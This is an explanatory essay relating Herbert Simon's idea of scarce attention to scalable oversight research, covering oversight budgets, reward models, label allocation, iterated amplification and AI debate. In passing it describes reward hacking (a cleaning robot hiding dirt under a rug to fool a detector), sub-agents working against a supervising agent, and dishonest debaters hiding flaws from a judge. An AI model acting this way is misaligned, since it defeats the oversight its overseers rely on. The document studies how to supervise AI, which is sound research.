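# Scarce human evaluation attention as the motivation for scalable oversight research

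## Simon's argument about scarce attention, and how to recognise an echo of it

Scalable oversight is a field of AI safety research that looks for ways to supervise AI systems when full human evaluation is too expensive or too difficult. One reason to want such methods is that people have limited time to check what AI systems do. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, described a general version of this problem in 1971, when he argued that plentiful information makes attention scarce. One can fairly ask how much scalable oversight research is motivated by this problem, and whether the researchers who started the field were repeating Simon, knowingly or not.

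Suppose a company uses an AI system that makes 400 changes to the company's code every day, and three engineers check them. Reading a change carefully takes 20 minutes, so each engineer can read 24 in an eight-hour day. Together they can read 72, which leaves 328 unread.

Some of those 328 changes may contain faults, and the faults go into the product. If the company also trains the system on the engineers' verdicts, it has a second problem, because more than four-fifths of what the system does yields no training signal. The training signal is the labels, rewards or comparisons from which a model learns what counts as good behaviour.

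Together, the engineers have 24 hours of reading time a day. The total human time available for evaluating a system is called the oversight budget. The term also covers the share of that time spent on a single action. If the engineers divided their time evenly among all 400 changes, each change would get 3.6 minutes.

Seventeen engineers could read everything, so the company has a shortage of time. People could evaluate the output correctly if they spent long enough on it, but there is too much of it. Suppose that one of the changes alters the code that encrypts customers' passwords and contains a flaw that none of the engineers knows enough cryptography to see. Forty engineers with the same training would miss it too, and so would one engineer with a free month. This is a shortage of ability, meaning that people could not evaluate the output correctly without help, however long they spent.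 The distinction is not always clear, because an engineer with five years to spare could study cryptography. It seems sensible to count that much retraining as help, since otherwise almost any lack of ability would count as a lack of time.

Four works from 2016 to 2022 show how researchers made the case for scalable oversight. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues listed it among the open problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the help of copies of that model. The same year, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue against each other before a human judge. Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported an experiment on oversight in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for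 Large Language Models* (2022). Amodei is an author of all four works and Christiano of the first three, so agreement among them is not independent evidence.

### From rabbits to printers

Simon won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics for his research on how organizations make decisions. His paper "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World" was published with a panel discussion in a 1971 volume edited by Martin Greenberger. The Conversable Economist blog post *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints long extracts from the paper.

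Simon argued that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, and therefore "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". This claim is called attention scarcity below. He explained it through an analogy with rabbits. His neighbours had bought their daughter a male and a female rabbit at Easter, and soon the neighbourhood was rich in rabbits. Simon pointed out that whether a place has many rabbits or few depends on how much lettuce there is for them to eat. A world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, and somebody or something has to settle which rabbits get it. In the analogy, the rabbits are information and the lettuce is attention.

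People have to allocate scarce attention, and to do that well they need to know what things cost. Simon thought they usually looked at the wrong cost, because most of the cost of information falls on whoever receives it. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them with the reading time included, which alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. The software company is in the same position, since the AI system may write a change for next to nothing, but the change still takes 20 minutes of an engineer's time.

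Organizations make this mistake on a larger scale. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes Simon's story of an unnamed Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind whenever a lot was happening in the world. The office replaced them with much higher-capacity line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the people who read the dispatches, including the Foreign Minister, could deal with the extra volume. Simon blamed habits left over from a time when information was rare, which he illustrated with Abraham Lincoln walking miles to borrow a book.

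Simon's answer to what the Foreign Office should have bought is a rule for designing information systems: a new computer or department reduces the demand on everyone else's attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". *Information and Attention*, an essay for managers, traces the rule to page 42 of the 1971 volume. Simon used the term information condenser for a system that takes in more of the information other people used to receive than it sends out. Here it is called an attention-conserving system. On page 43, he gave two ways to build one. It can receive and store information that would otherwise have gone to somebody else, or it can filter and transform what comes in so that the result takes fewer hours to absorb. A designer should therefore begin by deciding how much information the system will withhold.

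The rule counts only absorbed information that others were receiving before. Suppose the software company adds a second AI system, which summarises the 328 unread changes in ten pages. Those ten pages add to what the engineers read now, but they save more than a hundred hours a day compared with what the engineers would have to read to evaluate everything. The second comparison is the natural one for oversight, because oversight aims to cover behaviour that nobody currently checks. But it stretches Simon's wording, and a tool can pass this looser test while making its users busier.

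Withholding information also has drawbacks, which the political scientist Karl Deutsch raised on the same panel. In Caulfield's summary, Deutsch divided attention into several operations: noticing a target, tracking it, interpreting it, choosing a response, carrying it out and learning from the result. Several of these depend on memory. Deutsch worried that an organization that kept too little of the past would be unable to interpret new information, and he wanted some redundancy so that no single bottleneck could remove something important. The value of a filter that sends 72 changes to the engineers and holds back 328 depends on which 72 it selects.

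"Bottleneck" is a slightly misleading word here. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023), in *The Economics of Attention*, point out that everything in a bottle eventually gets through the neck, whereas most of the information that competes for attention is lost. The software company's backlog grows by 328 changes a day, so an unread change is in effect lost rather than waiting its turn.

Loewenstein and Wojtowicz define attention as the selective allocation of a "scarce, rivalrous mental resource" to some tasks at the expense of others. Rivalrous means that attention given to one task cannot also go to another. They describe an experiment in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave people a primary and a secondary task at once, and paid them for either only if they did the primary one perfectly. The subjects put the primary task first and, second by second, gave the secondary one whatever capacity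 was left. So people can direct their attention in response to financial incentives, at least in a laboratory.

Hours are only a crude measure of attention. In a 1957 study, listeners could follow one passage of prose at double speed but not two passages at normal speed, one in each ear, although the amount of speech was the same. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz conclude that attention is a cascade of different limits, which economists can often treat as one resource for convenience. Measuring an oversight budget in hours makes the same simplification. Three engineers who each follow one project may catch more than three who switch between twenty, even if they work the same number of hours.

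### What attention scarcity leaves out

Simon is better known for the broader idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people decide with limited knowledge and limited ability to calculate, so they cannot choose in the all-knowing way that classical economics assumes. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), lists three ways people fall short of that ideal: they do not know all the alternatives, they are uncertain about outside events, and they cannot calculate the consequences of their choices.

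None of these requires a flood of information. The case that first puzzled Simon, in 1934–35, involved two officials who ran Milwaukee's playgrounds together. They seemed to agree on the programme's goals, yet they quarrelled constantly over how to divide money between maintenance and supervising play. According to economics textbooks, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. They couldn't, and having less to read would not have helped, because nobody had a way to measure those results and because one of them saw a playground as a green space in a grey city while the other saw it as a place for children to play together with adult help.

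The 1971 panel included an example of each kind of shortage. Simon's father had taught him never to sign anything in the presence of a salesman. A fast talker can produce arguments more quickly than a listener can refute them, but Simon said that by the next day the listener has found the flaw. The listener was short of time, and waiting a night solves that. The economist Martin Shubik talked about the average stockholder, who is not protected by a full set of accounts. Waiting would not help such people because, as Shubik observed in the passage Caulfield quotes, it is easy to swindle them with footnotes they do not understand.

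The salesman's customer is an example of scarce attention, while the stockholder's trouble and the flaw in the encryption code are examples of bounded rationality. The difference matters for reading later work on AI, because some of the remedies in it resemble Simon's but have little to do with attention. Simon's lecture describes how people make intractable decisions tractable by accepting a satisfactory option instead of the best one, replacing an abstract goal with one they can measure, or dividing the decision among specialists. A proposal to split a hard question into easier ones echoes that lecture. Whether it also echoes the 1971 paper depends on whether the question needed splitting because attention was scarce.

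### Four claims to test

The 1971 argument comes down to four claims, and each of them can be right or wrong about a given piece of AI research.

1. **Human attention is the binding limit.** A limit is binding if relaxing it would improve the result. More computing power would leave the software company's 328 changes unread, and more reading hours would not.
2. **Abundant output is what makes attention scarce.** Attention can run short for other reasons. If checking a single change took a month, three engineers would fall behind a system that produced very little.
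3. **Attention should go where it is worth most.** The engineers should not read whichever 72 changes happen to arrive first.
4. **A helper must reduce what people have to read.** This is the rule from page 42, and a tool that produces useful analysis can still break it.

Anthony Oettinger, who also took part in the 1971 discussion, credited Simon with three principles in a list that Caulfield reproduces: attention is scarce, technology lets people put effort into processing information that they used to put into storing it, and people short of attention need somebody to filter and organize their surroundings. The point about storage has little bearing on evaluating an AI system. Surprisingly, the list does not mention abundant information as the cause of the scarcity, although that cause distinguishes Simon's argument from the ordinary complaint that everyone is busy.

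Simon limited his argument to certain circumstances. *infoglut* (McCarty, 2004), a message to a mailing list on computing in the humanities, quotes a 1978 article in which Simon allowed that information is almost always good where it is scarce and decisions are few and simple, but said that this changes where attention is "a major scarce resource". A work on AI oversight that mentions the cost of human labour but never the volume of output therefore matches Simon's argument only in part.

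### Explicit and implicit echoes

A paper echoes Simon explicitly if it cites him or uses his wording, such as "poverty of attention", and implicitly if it makes the same claims without doing either. A reader can easily check for explicit echoes by searching the text and the reference list. Recognising an implicit echo takes judgement, and even a good match is weak evidence that Simon influenced the paper.

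A researcher could arrive at parts of Simon's argument just by facing the same problem. Anybody with 400 changes to check and three engineers to check them will notice that reading time is the constraint, and will start to wonder which changes to read first. The idea of allocating a scarce resource is also much older and more widespread than Simon's work, and his own lecture mentions it as one of the standard modern definitions of economics. So the claims that attention is the limit and that it should go where it is worth most are the easiest to reach independently. The claim about abundance and the rule about helpers are more particular to Simon, so finding both in one work would be stronger evidence that it draws on him.

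Simon's phrase has also spread well beyond its source. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz call the 1971 passage "frequently cited". A researcher could easily have picked up the idea from a blog or a lecture without ever opening the paper, so a missing citation does not prove that Simon had no influence. But without a citation, a claim of influence needs better evidence than a resemblance, such as a borrowed example or an author's own account of where the idea came from.

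## The oversight budget: more behaviour than people can evaluate

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts AI accidents by what went wrong in the system's design. Some accidents happen because the designer picked the wrong objective. Scalable oversight is for cases where the designer knows the right objective, or could find out by asking somebody, but can't practically check the system's behaviour against it often. The system has to extrapolate from the few evaluations it gets, and may do so badly.

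"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a robot that cleans offices as its running example. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but put stray phones aside, because somebody probably wants the phone back. It could ask the people in the office whether they have lost anything, but it can't ask them all the time.

Ideally, the cleaning robot would maximise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody has time to do this for every training example, so designers rely on proxies, which are quick measurements that stand in for the thorough evaluation. Examples include whether the user seems happy on seeing the office and whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

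Relying on proxies makes two other problems worse. One is side effects, or damage that the objective doesn't account for. A user who inspected the office for hours would notice a broken vase, but a dirt detector would not. The other is reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designer wanted. A robot can score well on the dirt detector by sweeping everything under a rug, where a careful inspector would find it.

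Suppose, for illustration, that training the robot takes 100,000 episodes, each of which is one cleaning of one office, and that inspecting an episode properly takes two hours. Inspecting every episode would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 working years. If the whole oversight budget is one person's work for a year, that person can inspect 1% of the episodes, and the other 99,000 are never evaluated.

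The company has to infer those verdicts from the 1,000 it has. Suppose the dirt detector found nothing in 900 of the inspected offices, but inspectors found a serious fault, such as a phone in the bin, in 45 of them. If the company chose the 1,000 episodes at random, it can estimate that the detector also found nothing in about 89,100 of the others and that about 4,455 of those have a serious fault, but it doesn't know which ones.

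It can do better by working out when to trust the detector. Perhaps 200 of the 900 offices with spotless readings had rugs, and those offices contained 40 of the 45 faults. A spotless reading is then wrong 20% of the time in offices with rugs and less than 1% of the time elsewhere. Rare faults are harder to catch. If ten of the 100,000 episodes contain something disastrous, a random 1% inspection has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

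### Learning from episodes that nobody graded

Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In the semi-supervised version, it sees the reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes, but researchers still judge it on its reward across all of them.

There are two main versions. In the random version, chance determines which rewards the system sees. In the active version, the system asks to see the rewards that would teach it the most. For example, the cleaning robot might ask for inspections of offices with rugs. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the active version as the more interesting one.

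The simplest approach is to ignore the ungraded episodes, but then learning is very slow. Those episodes still show what happened, though not how good it was. The system can use them to learn how its surroundings respond to its actions, or to improve its estimates of where each situation tends to lead. It can also train a second model to predict the missing rewards, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. A model that learns from a limited number of human judgments to predict the judgments people would give elsewhere is called a reward model.

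The system also has to discover good proxies and learn when they hold. The robot might find that the answer to "is the room clean?" usually matches a detailed evaluation, and later that checking for visible dirt takes even less effort and is nearly as good. Amodei and colleagues hoped this would make systems more transparent, because hiding a mess under the rug would break the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. A robot that relied on that link would therefore avoid hiding the mess.

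They also expected such a system to seek as much quick feedback as it could get. Its requests could become a nuisance. If each answer takes ten seconds, one question about each of the 99,000 uninspected episodes would take people 275 hours to answer, or nearly seven working weeks.

The paper suggests two other approaches. In one, distant supervision, people provide information about the system's decisions in aggregate, or rules that give rough hints about many cases. For example, they might tell a language system that sentences contain at least one noun on average. A rule for the robot might be that throwing away anything with a screen is probably a mistake. Such a rule covers every episode, but someone has to think of it in advance.

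Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the work among several agents. A top-level agent takes a few abstract actions, such as "clean the kitchen", and delegates the details to sub-agents, which may delegate further. People need to evaluate only the top-level agent, and only occasionally, because it gives the sub-agents frequent artificial rewards. According to a footnote in the paper, sub-agents may act against the top-level agent's goals, just as that agent may act against its human users' goals. The oversight problem therefore also arises between the top-level agent and its sub-agents, where a machine has to do the supervising.

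Amodei and colleagues first proposed a very simple experiment. A system would learn a basic control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, while seeing the reward on only a random 10% of episodes. The experiment would test whether it learned nearly as quickly as a system that saw every reward. They thought success was quite likely because the reward in such tasks has a simple structure. Next would come Atari games, where a system might work out the scoring by requesting the reward for a few well-chosen frames, such as those in which enemy ships blow up. Humans would provide the rewards only later, on harder tasks, if learning needed few enough of them.

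A computer can calculate the reward for balancing a pole with very little computation, so the first experiment only simulates a shortage. Rewards can also be missing for reasons largely unrelated to people's time. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that a robot's reward outside the laboratory may depend on things that are hard to measure, such as the unknown positions of objects.

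### From Christiano's essays to a reward model

A footnote acknowledges that the section on semi-supervised reinforcement learning draws heavily on an informal essay from Paul Christiano's blog *AI Control*. Christiano's companion essay, *Efficient feedback*, explains why judgments take so much human time. Researchers can label a set of photographs once and train many models on it, but ratings of one system's answers are of limited use for the next system, which will give different answers. Even a single system's answers change as it learns, so people have to keep rating them.

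Christiano suggested training an evaluator to predict people's ratings, alongside the system it evaluates. He thought asking people to pick the best of several answers might work better than asking for scores, because comparisons still make sense as the answers improve. He wanted cheaper feedback because the methods for controlling AI that he found promising needed a lot of human interaction, and because the cost was already holding up experiments.

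A year after *Concrete Problems*, Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a reward model could save a great deal of human time. Their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, so having a person reward every action was out of the question. Instead, people watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices while the system trained on the model's predictions. If the model gives two clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

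*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

When two options have equal totals, the model predicts a 50% chance that a person will choose each one. A lead of one point raises the leader's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the model to fit the choices people made. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answered at random, since people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

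With 700 human comparisons per task, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which used 5,500 comparisons each. On one of them, *Qbert*, the system never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no hand-written reward, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, so the experiments with real human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

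That budget had to last throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, one system learned to play *Pong* without losing or scoring points, which led to endless volleys. The early clips had not covered the situations it later encountered. The cleaning company would have the same problem if it used all its inspections for the year on the robot's first few thousand episodes.

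The experiments also show that a limit can move quickly. For an Atari game, the computing cost about $25, and five hours of labour at the US minimum wage cost about $36. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of human judgments further was already bringing diminishing returns. But each judgment in these experiments took seconds, while inspecting the cleaning robot's work takes hours.

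### Many cheap judgments or a few careful ones

A year of inspection is enough for 1,000 two-hour judgments or 10,000 twelve-minute ones. Mallen and Belrose studied this kind of choice in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), which explicitly returns to the 2016 idea of scalable oversight as reducing the cost of good supervision. They trained language models on questions with two possible answers, using a mixture of accurate and unreliable labels. In the main experiments, an accurate label cost one unit of an invented currency and an unreliable one a tenth of that.

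Using only unreliable labels worked best with a budget of up to 64 units, and using only accurate ones worked best from 1,024 units. Between 256 and 512 units, a mixture worked better than either alone, because the model learned roughly what the task was from the unreliable labels and the accurate ones then corrected it. Larger models needed fewer accurate labels. On a set of exam questions, 256 to 1,024 accurate labels were enough to bring out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but not reliably enough for an 8-billion-parameter one.

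By those thresholds, the cleaning company should spend nearly all of its year on careful inspections. Relying on this result would be unwise, because the unreliable labels came from a small language model rather than from hurried people, and the tasks were ordinary text questions. The trend with model size seems more useful. If larger models keep needing fewer labels, each label can take longer, and a fixed budget can cover the careful inspections that the 2016 paper considered impractical.

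Training is not the only use of the budget, since people also have to check whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, estimated how many comparisons this takes. Let δ be the difference between 50% and the share of judgments that favour the new version. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

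*n* ≈ 2.63 / δ².

If people prefer the new version 56% of the time, δ is 0.06 and the evaluator needs about 731 judgments. Halving δ would quadruple that number. At two hours per comparison, establishing that one update was a slight improvement would use up nearly three-quarters of the cleaning company's year.

Lee proved that when the evidence is spread evenly over many kinds of question, no way of allocating judgments does substantially better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is. Screening for the most revealing questions helps only when a few kinds provide most of the evidence.

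In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a related problem, in which a company has AI predictions for many tasks and must divide a limited number of human labels among them. The best division depends on how much the human answers still vary after accounting for the AI predictions. If the tasks are equally important and cost the same to label, each should get labels in proportion to the square root of that remaining variance. The company doesn't know the variance in advance, so the paper's method estimates it from the labels as they come in.

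In simulations, the method matched the accuracy of giving every task the same number of labels while using up to 22.7% fewer labels. In a real survey with 68 questions, it used at most 4.5% fewer. The remaining variance differed about tenfold between the easiest and hardest questions, but the best allocation depends on the square root of the variance, which differed only about threefold, so an equal division was not too far from the best one. Gains were much larger in scenarios designed to have very uneven importance, cost and difficulty. Careful allocation is therefore most useful when a few cases matter far more than the rest. This may well be true of dangerous behaviour, though neither 2026 study tested that.

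### How closely the 2016 paper matches Simon

Simon's claim that human attention is the binding limit fits the motivating example in *Concrete Problems* well, because the user is short of time and faster computers would not provide more of it. But the paper's definition covers any objective that takes substantial resources to evaluate, whether evaluation requires a person's time or a laboratory test.

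The claim that abundant output causes the scarcity fits the paper less well. The cleaning company needs 200,000 hours because it has 100,000 episodes and each inspection takes two hours, and Amodei and colleagues emphasise the time each evaluation takes at least as much as the number of evaluations. Their clearest statement about volume is in a different section, on safe exploration, where they warn that a system may take too many exploratory actions for people to check, or take them too fast for people to judge. Growing AI output is also not among the three trends they say make safety research more urgent, which are reinforcement learning, more complex systems and environments, and greater autonomy.

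Active learning directly applies the idea that attention should go where it is worth most. However, it selects the episodes that teach the system most, and these may not be the most dangerous ones. Choosing well is also difficult. The 2017 experiments used the clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and on some tasks this worked worse than picking at random.

The paper doesn't mention Simon's rule that a helper must reduce what people have to read. A reward model reduces people's work only in comparison with inspecting every cleaning, which is a looser test because nobody was ever going to inspect the other 99,000. The robot's frequent questions would add to people's work.

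The paper does not explicitly echo Simon, and none of its 170 references is to him. It does cite economists, with references to Charles Goodhart's work on metrics that fail when they become targets and to Lars Peter Hansen's Nobel lecture. Its section on scalable oversight uses the word "attention" once, to describe the interest that language researchers had taken in distant supervision.

Machine learning's own habit of trying to use fewer labels is a better explanation for the budget language. In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano writes that "we would like to focus our attention" on the most informative cases, which does sound like Simon, but he goes on to call this a standard research problem in machine learning. *Concrete Problems*, from 2016, cites earlier work of this kind, including a 2014 paper on active reward learning and a 1998 paper on classifying documents when only some have labels.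 Ye and colleagues trace the square-root rule they build on to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, 37 years before Simon's argument about attention. *Concrete Problems* also uses the word "budget" outside oversight, when it proposes giving a robot a limited budget of impact on its surroundings.

This tradition accounts for the two claims the paper matches best, and the paper cites it directly. Simon, as one of the founders of AI, may have influenced the tradition, but showing this would require evidence from the tradition's history.

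## Getting more from each human judgment: iterated amplification and debate

The cleaning company had too few inspections, but it could at least tell from each one whether the robot had done well. For some tasks, a person couldn't tell even after an inspection. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) gave the examples of making economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. They described some of these tasks as "beyond human scale" because one person can neither do them nor understand enough information to judge how well an AI system did them. Economic growth would eventually show whether a policy worked, but a system that waits years for each piece of feedback learns very slowly.

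### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues proposed having copies of the model in training help a person answer questions. The person, called H, breaks a question into subquestions. Copies of the model, called X, answer those, and H combines the answers. X then learns to produce the combined answer in one step. The improved copies can help H with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

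Suppose a person, H, has to choose the better of two designs for a city's transit system. H might ask one copy of the model X to compare their costs, another to compare their usefulness, and a third to look for risks, then decide how much each consideration matters. X starts out answering at random, so at first H gets no real help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to give those answers, and with its help H can then answer slightly harder questions.

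Having H help produce every training example would take an enormous amount of human time, so Christiano and colleagues train another model, H′, to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines answers. People work through a sample of questions with X's help, and H′ learns from the records. H′ and X then answer many more questions without any people, and X learns from those answers. H′ plays much the same role as a reward model, and its stated purpose is to "reduce the burden on the human expert". The paper first justifies the method by the difficulty of the tasks, then treats saving human effort as a practical matter.

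The experiments used five puzzles with known answers. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the task is to find where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. To find the result of 13 applications, H asks X for the result of six, asks again for the result of six more, and looks up the last step. The other four tasks are working out a variable defined in terms of other variables, adding up a function's values over the inputs that match a pattern, measuring the distance between two points in a network, and finding which of several trees contains a given point.

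X learned all five puzzles with 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. Learning them directly from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question and somewhat more training steps, but hundreds of times fewer expert responses.

However, H was a hand-coded algorithm, so the experiments did not measure human attention. If a person spent five minutes on each call, 24,000 calls would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more calls, and they acknowledged that the experiments did not test whether people can break up real problems in this way.

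Christiano and colleagues think people can do it because organizations often outperform individuals. Simon also studied organizations, but he wanted them to economise on their members' attention, while Christiano and colleagues point out that collaboration between copies of X doesn't have to be efficient, as long as it helps at all. They add that copies of X can work one after another and have no office politics. None of the advantages they list concerns how much the person at the top has to read. The paper doesn't cite Simon, and the only title in its references that mentions attention is "Attention Is All You Need", which is about a component of neural networks.

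### Debate

Amplification depends on H asking good subquestions. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having an opposing model find what matters instead. Two models, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each model for winning. After training, people can ask for an answer without holding a debate.

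The debate proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a model does best by telling the truth, because its opponent will expose any lie. Irving and colleagues say experiments are needed to determine whether the claim holds in a given setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The possible points and replies form a huge tree, but the debate follows only one path through it, leaving out Bali's beaches and Alaska's summers, for example. If both debaters are good, each picks the best available reply at every turn, so the losing side had no better argument on any other path. Similarly, an amateur can tell which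 of two Go professionals is probably stronger by watching one game and looking at the score.

Counting prime numbers shows how much work debate can save a judge. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 and has to split her count between the two halves of the range. She says there are 95 up to 500 and 74 above it. Her numbers have to add up, so if the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. Bob knows that the upper half contains 73, so he challenges that count. Alice splits that half in turn, Bob challenges a part she has miscounted, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number, such as 871, which Alice says is prime. The judge finds that 871 is 13 × 67, and Bob wins. The judge has done some addition and checked one number instead of 1,000. With a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 rounds, and the judge would still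 check only one number.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, gives a more general version. A judge who can do only computations whose length is a polynomial in the size of the question, such as its square, can solve the class of problems called P alone. If somebody else supplies a solution to check, the judge can handle the class NP. By judging a debate between perfect players, the same judge can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real models are not perfect players and people are not error-free algorithms.

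"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six pixels and 48.2% from four. When the debaters chose the pixels, the correct side won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four.

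In those results, the liar had to name a digit at the start and stick to it. When the liar could switch digits, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The experiment shows that well-chosen evidence can make up for seeing very little, and a judge with little time needs that kind of evidence. But the experiment limited pixels rather than time, and the judge was not a person.

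The paper says little about human time. "Human time is expensive" is the third of five complications it lists that the basic version ignores, and it suggests using a reward model to judge most of the debates. The first two complications are closer to Simon's concern, because they involve questions and answers too big to show to a person, such as a question about the whole internet or a 100-page answer. In those cases, the debaters would show the judge only small parts. The paper does not cite Simon, but it does cite psychologists on how people judge arguments, including studies that disagree about whether time pressure makes judges more biased.

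### How little the judge has to read

Later work on debate focused more on the human effort it requires. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that would suit the software company. One model writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which uses a library. The first model cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. An engineer can settle this by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the change.

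Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) addressed a similar problem in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. A misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions of dollars, but having experts read a whole contract for one training label would be far too expensive. They proved that a fixed number of human judgments can be enough, however long the contract is. The honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computation, whereas the 2018 theory allowed it an unlimited amount.

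The proof assumes that the honest debater can write out an argument that people could check from beginning to end if they had the time. The theorem therefore helps when people lack the time to check an argument, but not when they couldn't follow it however long they had.

A fixed number of judgments can also be very large. In the version that allows for disagreement among people, Alice might leave a study out of a review, claiming that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters. Even when the final conclusion is no more sensitive than the individual judgments, the published protocol requires the share to be within 1/600 of her estimate and uses about 20 million judgments to check this. Researchers rarely try to keep such numbers small in proofs of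 this kind, and a practical version could probably use far fewer judgments. But the theorem guarantees only that the number won't grow with the length of the contract.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, made the judge's reading the quantity to minimise. They describe human time as "typically one of the most expensive resources" and count how many bits the judge has to read to reach the right verdict. They represent a computation as a circuit of *s* gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts this or points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Reading Bob's pointer takes log₂(*s*) bits, and checking the gate takes three more, for its output and two inputs. The total is at most

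log₂(*s*) + 3.

That is about 23 bits for a million gates and about 43 for a trillion. The paper's conclusion mentions about 20 queries for a million-bit input, regardless of the problem's complexity. This is too optimistic as a general rule, because 20 is roughly the minimum for any problem that depends on all million bits, and the upper limit rises with the size of the circuit.

The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge never makes a mistake, and everyone knows the circuit. It also does not account for the length of Alice's text, which is a million bits here.

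The number of bits a judge reads is a poor measure of how long the judge has to think. Twenty of the 23 bits are only an address, so the judge makes one small check. In a debate about a contract, that check might be whether a clause is fair to a tenant. The answer is a single bit, but reaching it could take an hour and good knowledge of housing law. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values, limited debaters and tests with real language models as open problems.

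### Flaws that neither debater can find

A judge who checks only one step of an argument relies on the opposing debater to pick a flawed one. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that the opponent often can't. In their experiments, people debated physics questions in front of human judges, and a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong somewhere, though neither knew where.

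They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians can prove that it has prime factors but can't find them. Suppose the dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to say which. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every step the judge could check is true.

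A judge with little time is especially unlikely to find a flaw hidden in a long argument. If an argument has a million steps and one is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding it. A judge with time to check every step would have little need for a debate. Barnes and Christiano thought this problem might also limit amplification, and that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments short or robust enough to avoid it.

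The 2025 paper's answer, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice breaks her argument into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice must then pick a probability she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose she offers ten subclaims, and both sides know that one is false but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false, so her conclusion fails. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does this again at the next level, he will be off by about one point. Her reward depends on the size of his error, so she gains very little.

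Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Bob can do this, on average, with computation comparable to Alice's. But he may need much more than Alice when she offers many subclaims at once, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. The machines do this extra computation, so it doesn't add to the judge's work.

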